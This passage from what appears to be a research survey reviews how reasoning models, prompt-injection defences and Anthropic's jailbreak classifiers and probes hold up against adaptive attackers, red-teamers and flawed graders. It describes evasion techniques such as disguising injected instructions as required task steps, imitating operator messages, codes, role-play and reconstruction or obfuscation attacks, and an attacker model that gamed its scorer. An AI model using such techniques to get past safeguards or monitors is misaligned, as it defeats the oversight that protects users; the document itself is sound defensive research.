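An attacker can also try to make the model reason less. The researchers found a prompt that did this and combined it with 64 examples of the wrong behaviour. The combination worked well against o1-mini and less well against o1-preview. This attack is easier to notice than most because monitors could flag an unusually short chain of thought.

At nearly every requested level of reasoning, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in the typical case. In those cases the model seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops, which an attacker might learn to cause. So although longer reasoning helps on average, a particular answer isn't necessarily safer because the model took longer over it.

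Later attacks disguise a harmful goal as a legitimate step in a longer task. According to *Capability-Routed Guard* (2026), two such attacks succeeded every time against unprotected reasoning models. The paper's defence separates the user's task from untrusted text, applies more reasoning to riskier requests and checks the chain of thought for consistency. It cut the success rate to 15% or less for every attack family tested against Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. An earlier defence held one of these attacks to 1%, but another succeeded 85% of the time, so a good result against known attacks may not hold for new ones.

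### Reasoning that the attacker can read

OpenAI hides the full chain of thought from users, but many open models show it. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) examined how showing it affects robustness. They first checked whether OpenAI's result held for 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Because OpenAI had given few details of how it lengthened the reasoning, they used budget forcing, a simple method proposed by other researchers. It cuts the reasoning off at a set number of tokens or adds the word "Wait" if the model stops early.

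Longer reasoning also helped when the reasoning was hidden. When the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the model QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of planted instructions, up from about 35%, and resisted about 80% of attempts to extract a secret from its prompt, up from about 60%. Its refusals of harmful requests hardly changed, which agrees with OpenAI's finding on ambiguous policies.

The trend reversed when Wu and colleagues judged the chain of thought instead of the final answer. For a 14-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek R1 series, robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. Each extra token is another chance to leak something, much as each repeated attempt is another chance for an attack to succeed. If each token carried, for illustration, a 0.01% risk of a leak, the total risk would be 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for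 16,000.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A password or a set of dangerous instructions is as useful to an attacker in the chain of thought as in the answer. A planted instruction in the chain of thought is harmless if the final answer ignores it, and a model may repeat the instruction only to reject it. Wu and colleagues make the same distinction. The steepest decline they measured was for planted instructions, so it is also the least worrying in practice.

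Hiding the reasoning solves only part of the problem. Some models call external tools in the middle of their reasoning, and a harmful call does damage before there is a final answer to check. In a simulation of this, one model's robustness fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. In a public competition, people also got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

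### Inputs that the model misreads

The other weak point was altered photographs, which fooled OpenAI's model 46% of the time, and still 39% of the time with the most reasoning tested. Accuracy on the unaltered versions also rose, so this small gain may partly reflect better classification in general.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* offers the explanation that reasoning can enforce a rule only if the model still understands the attacked input well enough to follow instructions about it. The researchers used a white-box attack on three vision-language models and told the models to disregard any text in the image. The attack succeeded against the model with no adversarial training, and the instruction didn't help a moderately robust one. For the model with the most adversarial training, the instruction raised the attacker's loss after 300 steps from 12.4 to 21.1, leaving the attacker much further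 from the goal. Longer reasoning also did little for a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model until the researchers adversarially trained the part that processes images. These results suggest that reasoning adds to the protection from adversarial training but can't replace it.

### Reasoning models in 2026

Leading models now all reason, but their robustness differs widely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares models on a fixed set of prompt injections, all with extended thinking, Anthropic's name for longer reasoning. An attacker given 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of succeeding at least once against Opus 5, 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 43.9% against the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. The attacks were static, and the other companies' models may have had extra safeguards, so the ranking is only approximate. Still, differences this large must come mostly from something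 other than whether a model reasons.

Tests of the same model with and without extended thinking give mixed results. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's published results, lists single-attempt success rates for attacks on agents that operate a computer. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 12.0% with extended thinking and 14.4% with the standard setting. For the much more robust Mythos Preview, it was 0.43% with extended thinking and 0.39% without. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that, in browser tests with safeguards switched on, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time with thinking and never without it. None of these comparisons shows a drop like the one in OpenAI's arithmetic tasks, where the success rate fell to zero.

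Training seems to matter more than longer reasoning. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques.

Reasoning models also remain vulnerable to plain persuasion. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) put nine of them under pressure over several turns of conversation. Most did better than ordinary chat models, but misleading suggestions worked on all of them. Self-doubt and giving in to social pressure accounted for half of the failures.

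*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports an automated test of Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 using 7,826 harmful requests. Nearly all fixed disguises failed, and most of the successes came from attacks that kept revising the prompt. Longer reasoning may help a model detect a disguise, but an attacker can keep searching for one that it misses.

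More capable reasoning can also make each successful jailbreak more harmful. A complicated jailbreak often makes the model worse at the attacker's task, which gives some protection. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss for 28 jailbreaks. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort lost 7.7%. The two models differ in more than reasoning effort, but developers of leading models can't rely on jailbreaks to make the answers worse.

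### More capable attackers

The automated red-teamer in OpenAI's study was itself a reasoning model, so reasoning can help either side. The pairings that Panfilov and colleagues tested make it possible to estimate how much the attacker's ability matters. They define the capability gap as

gap = log( a / (1 − a) ) − log( t / (1 − t) )

where a and t are the attacker's and the target's scores on the MMLU-Pro exam, as fractions. For the median target,

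log( p / (1 − p) ) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

where p is the share of harmful requests on which the best attack works within 25 tries. Take a deployed model that scores 70%. An attacker that scores 50% should succeed on about 9% of requests, one that matches the target on 31%, and one that scores 85% on 68%. The target is the same in all three cases. The strongest attacker in the study scored only about 62%, so the higher figures assume that the curve also holds for more capable attackers.

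Exam scores are only an indirect measure of skill at attacking. Attack success correlated most closely with scores on the social-science parts of the exam, including psychology, and less with scores on science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that good attackers rely on persuasion, though a correlation among models that differ in many ways can't prove it. They recommend that developers measure a new model's persuasive and attacking abilities before release, as well as its technical knowledge.

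A specialised attacker may not need general ability. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes models with only 1 billion parameters that learned through reinforcement learning to jailbreak much larger ones. Judging by the capability gap, one would have expected the smaller models to fail. Panfilov and colleagues reply that attackers trained against one target often do poorly against newer ones, so this exception may apply less widely than it seems to.

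### Reasoning models as attackers

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) tested how little help a capable attacker needs in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*. They gave four reasoning models a harmful goal and written instructions to jailbreak another model, then had each one hold ten-turn conversations with each of nine target models. The test used 70 harmful requests. Three language models, two of which were also targets, rated the replies from 0 to 5. Only a 5, given for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow, counted as a success.

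The overall success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests succeeded in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. A typical conversation was much less likely to succeed. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of requests against at least one target, while Qwen3 235B succeeded on only 12.86%, largely because it kept revealing its strategy to the target or lost track of its role as the attacker.

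Success rates varied just as much between targets. At least one attacker succeeded on 90% of requests against DeepSeek-V3, 61.43% against GPT-4o, 34.29% against o4-mini and 2.86% against Claude 4 Sonnet. The reasoning model o4-mini did no better than Llama 3.1 70B (32.86%), an older model that doesn't reason at length.

When the researchers put the requests to the targets directly, even the weakest target gave an answer with the top harm rating to only 4.28% of them. The conversations therefore made a large difference. But Hagendorff and colleagues didn't test attackers without extended reasoning, so they can't say how much of the success came from reasoning and how much from having ten turns.

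### Why a fixed model becomes easier to attack

A developer's tests before release cover only the attackers available at the time, and turning a newer open model into a stronger attacker takes little work. Panfilov and colleagues removed the safety training from their attackers with fewer than 1,500 examples, and Hagendorff and colleagues turned models into attackers with written instructions alone. An attack that once took a skilled person's time can then run unattended against many targets. Panfilov and colleagues therefore advise providers to retest deployed systems whenever a substantially stronger open model comes out.

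The provider of a hosted model can respond by giving the model more time to reason, at least on tasks where the rules are clear. The provider can't do this for copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, and whoever runs such a copy can reduce the reasoning.

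## Twelve published defences retested against adaptive attackers

A fixed system becomes easier to attack as attackers improve, but many published defences may never have been robust. Their developers had tested them only on known attack texts or against generic automated attacks with small budgets. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues retested twelve of these defences with attacks adapted to each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The researchers came mainly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and their study was published in 2026 at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference.

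The defences fall into four groups. Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add text to the model's prompt. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on known attacks. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters that flag suspicious text. Data Sentinel and MELON run a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks, and the others are meant mainly to stop prompt injection.

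### Access, budget and methods

The attackers' access to the models varied. Only a gradient attack on RPO needed the model's parameters. Some attacks used the probabilities that the target gave to particular words, while others needed only its output and, if there was a filter, the filter's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all rather than how much work it would take. In their view, a defence that a cluster of processors can break within a day doesn't offer the kind of security that encryption does.

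All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some inputs, scores the results, keeps the best and uses them to write new ones. There were four families:

- **Gradient attacks** used GCG, the white-box method that Howe and colleagues also used. They are still unreliable on text.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacking model on its own successes and failures. It had 32 sessions of five tries for each case, and it received the methods section of the paper that described the defence.
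- **Automated search** has one language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts while another rates the results from 1 to 10. It had up to 800 tries per scenario.
- **Human red-teaming** took the form of a public competition.

Most prompt injection tests used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated agent tasks. Most jailbreak tests used harmful requests from HarmBench, another public benchmark. The table gives the share of scenarios or requests on which the attack succeeded.

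| Defence | Group | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | – | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Hidden check | 23% | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests used different models and tasks. Even with the same defence, Spotlighting, the search succeeded in 99% of scenarios against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 47% against GPT-5 Mini. The added prompts also contributed little to the lowest static rates. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static attack succeeded 30% of the time with no defence and 28% with Spotlighting.

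### Why the defences failed

Prompting defences give the model extra instructions, and attackers got around them with instructions of their own. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Successful injections often presented the attacker's action as a step the agent had to complete before the user's task. Emphasising the user's task doesn't help, because the agent follows the injection in order to finish that task. RPO optimises its added text against known jailbreaks, but the reinforcement-learning attacker still succeeded on 98% of requests.

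StruQ and MetaSecAlign train a model to follow the user and ignore instructions in the data it reads. Both trained their models on attacks from a limited set of methods, and the models didn't learn to resist other methods. The attacker beat StruQ in every case tested, usually by making its text look like a message from the system's operator. Earlier image classifiers trained on weak, ready-made attacks failed in much the same way.

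Most of the filters are small language models trained on examples of harmless and malicious text. Many successful injections read like routine office procedures, such as a note about logging a change to a calendar. A filter that blocked every such note would also block a lot of legitimate email. PIGuard was the hardest filter to beat, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

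The hidden checks failed because an attack could pass them and still work. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if the model fails. The attacker found text that let the model repeat the key but redefined the user's task. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a neutral request to summarise replacing the user's request. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON flags the text as containing an injection. The search found injections that worked only in the first run, some of them by chance. An attacker who knew the design could write instructions that applied only to the user's task, which raised the attack's success rate from 76% to 95%.

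### The human competition

More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. They wrote injections, watched how the agent responded and tried again, without knowing which defence was in place, if any. Nasr and colleagues compared people with the automated search in 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

The comparison favours the human attackers, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario, while the search ran only once. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the other two did worse than the search. The 100% figure is therefore the participants' combined result rather than the success rate of a typical expert, though public systems also face many attackers.

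Most individual submissions failed. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate rose from 9.3% without a defence to 23.8% with PromptGuard, but the filter probably did not cause the increase. Participants varied in skill, and the prizes rewarded shortening an attack that already worked, which added successful submissions.

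### What a failed attack can establish

One successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, but a failed attack doesn't prove it, since a better attack may exist. If N independent tries of an attack all fail, its true success rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. For example, the static attack failed in all 80 scenarios against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, so its success rate on similar scenarios is probably below 4%. That limit doesn't apply to other attacks, and the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of the same scenarios.

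Public test sets make the problem worse because developers can fit a defence to them, even without meaning to. *LocalAlign* (2026) found that simple, unoptimised attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 1.44% of the time on data similar to its training examples, but more than 40% of the time on several unfamiliar datasets.

Nasr and colleagues therefore recommend that developers try hard to break their own defences, release the code and make it easy for others to attack the system. Human testers should know how the defence works. The researchers also warn against treating their own attacks as a new fixed test, since a defence could overfit to those too.

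Whether a successful attack refutes a defence depends on what the developer claimed. If the developer claims that a filter halves the number of break-ins, one break-in doesn't refute that. To support the claim, the developer needs reliable attack success rates with and without the filter.

### Errors in automatic grading

Those rates usually depend on an automatic grader. Nasr and colleagues found that their reinforcement-learning attacker sometimes learned to exploit the scoring. Against StruQ, it repeated a string many times, which raised its score without showing anything about the defence. The researchers therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

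Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared graders with human verdicts on 596 replies. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are really harmful, and recall is the share of harmful replies that the grader flags. A classifier built for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it reported too many successes. Three chat models used as graders had precision between 0.81 and 0.94 but recall between 0.06 and 0.65, so they could miss most successes. The two measures give a rough correction:

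true success rate ≈ reported rate × precision / recall

With the classifier's figures, the correction lowers a reported 60% to about 51%. For a chat model with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3, it raises a reported 15% to 45%. The correction doesn't carry over well to other tests, because precision depends on how common harmful replies are.

Small graders can miss nearly all harmful answers. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026), graders with 8 or 9 billion parameters gave success rates as low as 1.0% on one set of replies, against a comparison figure of 24.8%. They tended to label harmful answers as evasive.

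Repeated attempts instead inflate an attack's measured success rate, because the grader can wrongly flag a harmless reply on any try. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, an attack that achieves nothing will appear to succeed on about 10% of requests within ten tries. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for replies that an automatic grader had flagged as harmful, and people judged only 1,437 of them harmful. In one comparison, an attack that relies on thousands of random variations had the highest success rate before correction for false positives and the lowest afterwards. Four other graders did little better than chance on a balanced sample of these replies, and sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. The sample exaggerates how bad graders are in general, because it left out the many plain refusals that they classify easily.

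Even a simple rule can miscount successful attacks. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) checked a benchmark that counts an injection as successful if a certain word appears in the reply. In 1,024 replies, the rule gave 67 false positives, often because the word appeared inside a longer one, as "cat" does in "indicate". They replaced the rule with nine verdicts from three language models, all of which had to agree, and found no scoring errors in the same replies. AgentDojo largely avoids the problem by checking whether the agent took the attacker's action.

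### Ordinary attackers and combined defences

The retest doesn't measure what ordinary attackers achieve. Someone who plants instructions in an email usually can't watch the agent's response or read a filter's confidence score. PIGuard stopped the static attack in at least 99% of scenarios on every model tested, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks.

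But most of the defences failed after fairly few tries. In the scenarios where the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of tries was 13 with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting, 20 with MELON and 46 with PIGuard. The search has also become cheap. Chen and colleagues built a version that costs less than $200 for all 80 scenarios, even if all 800 tries at each scenario fail.

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tested a much weaker attacker, a 7-billion-parameter model on a consumer graphics card with ten tries at each of 300 harmful requests. The self-reminder in the table is a note after the user's message that tells the defended model to decline harmful requests. The layered defence combines this note with Spotlighting and has the defended model check its reply before release.

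| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B, static | Qwen2.5-7B, ten tries | Llama-3.1-8B, static | Llama-3.1-8B, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On Llama, Spotlighting and the self-reminder perform equally well in the static test, but Spotlighting fails about twice as often against repeated attempts, so the static test would mislead a developer choosing a defence. On Qwen, most of the increase in attack success came from trying again rather than from learning from the replies. With no defence, the attacker succeeded on 72 of 100 requests when it could read the replies and on 70 when it knew only that each try had failed.

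Bayoumi and colleagues used a single classifier to grade every condition. Ten tries produce more false successes than one, so the classifier's errors can affect their comparisons, although they argue that using it for every condition prevents this. An error rate of 1% could account for most of the increase for the layered defence on Llama, but only about a quarter of the increases on Qwen.

The experiment also addresses the objection that the retest examined most of the defences singly. Layers help most when they fail on different requests. On Qwen, 73% of the requests that broke through Spotlighting also broke through the self-reminder, so combining the two added little. Checking the reply added more, because the check runs separately from the attacker's text. The layered defence still failed on 45.0% of requests on Qwen. It also refused more harmless requests worded to look harmful, 19.6%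 instead of 9.6% on Qwen and 25.6% instead of 8.0% on Llama. These are small models with simple layers, so the result doesn't settle how well commercial systems with specially trained classifiers would do.

### A reply from MetaSecAlign's developers

Two of MetaSecAlign's developers, Sizhe Chen and David Wagner, accepted the result and worked on a stronger defence with Chawin Sitawarin, who had built the automated search for the retest. Chen and colleagues blame MetaSecAlign's training, which used weak, fixed attacks and a loss function that kept the model close to an original that was easy to attack.

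Let x be a clean input and x′ the same input with an injection. Write r(x′) for the odds that the model in training gives the right reply rather than the one the attacker wants, and r₀ for the same odds in the original model. MetaSecAlign minimises

−log σ( β · [log r(x′) − log r₀(x′)] )

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 and β is a constant. SecPO, the new method, changes one term:

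−log σ( β · [log r(x′) − log r₀(x)] )

The loss now compares the model being trained with the original model on the clean input, instead of with the original model under attack. Suppose the original model favours the attacker's reply by 100 to 1 under attack and the right reply by 100 to 1 on the clean input. If a partly trained model gives the two replies even odds under attack, its odds for the right reply are 100 times higher than the original model's under attack, so the old loss pushes it only weakly to improve further. Those odds are still 100 times lower than the original model's on the clean input, so the new loss keeps pushing strongly.

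Chen and colleagues also trained on stronger attacks. For each training example, an automated attacker made 240 tries against the current version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and they reused the resulting attacks to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B. On a test of planted instructions, an 800-try search succeeded 93.7% of the time against the Qwen model trained with MetaSecAlign's method. Training on the stronger attacks lowered this to 60.9%, and adding the new loss lowered it to 13.3%. Average scores on tests of ordinary ability hardly changed.

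They then repeated the search from the retest on the same 80 AgentDojo scenarios. It succeeded in 81.3% of scenarios against the undefended Qwen model, 78.8% with MetaSecAlign and 8.8% with SecPO. The average cost of a successful attack rose from $5.92 to $34.90. Chen and colleagues say the model matches the security of GPT-5.5, which they describe as at least a hundred times larger, so training seems to matter more here than size.

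This is good evidence that training can make a model much more robust to prompt injection. But the main tests used automated attackers, and people had outperformed the automated search in the competition. Chen and colleagues also switched off the model's reasoning and assumed that the agent always knows which text is untrusted. They published the model's parameters, yet their main threat model excludes attackers who use them. As in the retest, many of the injections that still succeeded presented the attacker's action as a necessary part of the user's task.

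### Other defences tested adaptively from the start

Testing a defence against an adaptive attack isn't enough if the attack is weak or is the only one used. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to respond to an attacked input as the original model would respond to the clean one, with separate feedback on each token. In their tests, an attacker trained to beat it succeeded on 9.0% of examples within ten tries, compared with 94.0% against MetaSecAlign. Chen and colleagues later attacked SecOPD with an 800-try search and succeeded 86.7% of the time. Retraining it on their stronger attacks reduced that to 34.4%.

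*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports an average success rate of 2.9% across six adaptive attacks on a defended 4-billion-parameter model. The most effective of the six succeeded against the undefended model only 57.5% of the time, whereas the search attack in the retest succeeded against two of three undefended models in every scenario. The low rate may therefore be partly due to weaker attacks.

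Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent, which checks an agent's actions against rules enforced outside the model. Progent cut the success rate of a static attack from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to defeat it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The adaptive attack was probably a poor one, since it did worse than the static attack. The researchers suggest that disguising the injected instructions to get past Progent also made the agent less likely to follow them. They work for a company that builds similar tools, and they acknowledge that one handwritten attack on a small model can't establish that the approach is robust.

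Nasr and colleagues left out a related kind of defence, in which the agent commits to a plan before it reads any untrusted text. Their attacks would necessarily have failed in most of the chosen scenarios, because the injection arrives too late to change the plan. But such an agent can't do tasks in which the next step depends on what it reads.

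## Anthropic's classifiers against universal jailbreaks

The filters that failed in Nasr and colleagues' retest were mostly small detectors for prompt injection in general. Anthropic has trained classifiers for the narrower job of stopping its chatbot from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They mainly target universal jailbreaks. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* that a non-expert trying to make such a weapon would need detailed, correct answers to many questions in a row, and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. A jailbreak that works only occasionally is therefore of little use to them.

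### From written rules to a classifier

Anthropic starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language that sorts content into permitted and prohibited classes. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and explaining how to purify restricted chemicals is prohibited. The rules become training data in four steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests in every class, along with harmless and harmful replies.
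2. Language models translate and paraphrase these examples, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks and invent new attacks.
3. The researchers add harmless requests and replies that they collected from contractors.
4. They train two language models on the combined data, one to check inputs and the other to check outputs.

If a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules and repeat the process.

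The input classifier checks the prompt. It also learns to block attempts to set up a code, because a coded reply could look innocent to the output classifier, which sees only the reply. The output classifier has to work while the reply is still appearing on the user's screen. After each token k it estimates p_k, the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. Training minimises

Σ BCE(y, p_k), summed over all positions k

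plus a term that keeps the classifier good at predicting ordinary text. Here y is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as p_k moves away from y. In use, the system stops the reply at the first token where p_k exceeds a threshold. Since it can't take back text that the user has already read, the researchers gradually replaced p_k during training with the highest score so far. A lower threshold stops harmful replies earlier, but a single high score then cuts off more harmless ones.

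### Red-teaming the prototype

Anthropic hired outsiders to attack a prototype through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to find security flaws. Of the 405 people invited, 183 actively took part over two months. They tried to find a single jailbreak that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten prohibited questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. An automatic grader with a checklist counted an answer as a success if it contained at least half as much of the relevant detail as an unguarded model's answer.

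None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six, and none answered more than five in as much detail as the unguarded model. The software developer Simon Willison objected to making all ten answers the goal, because a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions still exposes a gap. Sharma and colleagues defend the goal on the grounds that making a weapon takes many steps. Their most successful participant obtained fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting all of them in a ten-step process is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and that the attacker has no other source for the missing answers. An attacker who can find them in a textbook would do much better.

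The high-scoring reports also overstate what the attackers gained. In many of them, the attackers had reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or had produced replies so long that they happened to match items on the checklist. One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a software bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply.

Thousands of hours of attacks on the prototype failed, but it also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so nobody could have sold it. The failed attacks are therefore weak evidence of how robust a system that people would be willing to use would be.

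### A usable version and a public challenge

Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers, with a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds, to block information about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the work, reports that 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, but this increase was not statistically significant.

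The 0.38-point increase applies to a system that covers only chemical weapons. A system built with the same method but using the broader constitution from the red-teaming programme refused about 1.74% of traffic. The 4.4% figure comes from a static test, although some of the prompts used methods designed to get past classifiers.

Larger classifiers were consistently more robust across five model sizes, and the input classifier's performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar attacks shrank as size increased. Training on more data and more kinds of rewording also helped. Howe and colleagues also found that larger classifiers generalise a little further from the attacks they were trained on.

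Anthropic opened a public challenge in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 conversations with the system. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, and one of them had a universal jailbreak. A second jailbreak was borderline universal, because it needed parts of the answer in the prompt and changes for some questions. The winning methods included codes, role-play and replacing suspicious words with innocent ones.

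Participants had some advantages over a real attacker. A grader told them whether each answer was good enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. Under these conditions, the classifiers lasted less than a week against a few hundred motivated people.

### Judging the whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) identifies two kinds of attack that exploited the separation between the two classifiers. A reconstruction attack scatters a harmful request through harmless material and has the model put it back together. An obfuscation attack gets the model to disguise its reply so that only someone who has read the prompt can understand it.

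Like many complicated jailbreaks, both often made the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that an attacker could find a disguise that reduces the model's capability less.

Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which checks the reply together with the prompt as the model writes. It needed no new training method, because the existing input classifier already worked well for this. But the safeguards used 50% more compute, because a larger model had to check every reply.

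A cascade of two classifiers reduced the compute required. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a larger one, which makes the decision. The small one can raise many false alarms because an alarm only leads to a second check. It passed on about 10% of traffic. The cascade, more efficient software and newer models together cut compute to less than a fifth of what the single exchange classifier used. OpenAI also uses a cascade, but according to Cunningham and colleagues its first stage only detects sensitive topics such as biology, while Anthropic's looks for signs of a jailbreak.

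### Probes on internal activations

The small first classifier still accounted for about 77% of the cascade's cost, because it had to check everything. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, which uses calculations that the guarded model has already done. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds them up:

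z_k = w · a_k + b,  p_k = σ(z_k)

Here a_k contains the activations at token k, w and b are learned, and σ turns the total into a probability. A probe on Gemma 3, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

Training a probe to work token by token is difficult because each training text has only one label. If two texts begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that paragraph. The researchers therefore averaged the probe's score, z, over 16 tokens and weighted each position's penalty in proportion to exp(z). A position with a score of 4 then counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a score of −4, so the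 probe can give the harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty, even if the text later turns harmful. A confident false alarm in a harmless text still incurs a large penalty.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe did almost as well as a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. Averaging their scores worked much better than either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. The final system runs the probe on all traffic, sends about 5.5% of it to the classifier, and uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block.

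Anthropic says probes on a model's activations are harder to fool than classifiers that only see text, because an attacker has less control over the activations than over the words. A probe also uses the guarded model's internal representation of the text, so a disguise that gets past a small external classifier may not get past the probe. Both arguments are plausible, but the direct comparison used recorded attacks that weren't designed to fool a probe. Red-teaming the complete system provides better evidence.

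### Comparing the four systems

Cunningham and colleagues ran a bounty programme against each system, with eight target questions. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if, on more than five of the questions, it produced answers with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. The compute column shows how much compute the safeguards use relative to the oldest system.

| System | Compute | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
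|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Two-classifier cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly saves a lot of compute. Anthropic puts its total compute use at about 1% of what running Claude Opus 4 takes.

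The improvement in robustness is less certain, because red-teamers found so few high-risk jailbreaks. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The researchers also replaced half of the questions and changed the rewards between campaigns, and the systems guarded different Claude models. Still, red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, and its one high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to find.

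In a like-for-like comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Anthropic announced a larger drop of 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% figure came from a different system and a small sample.

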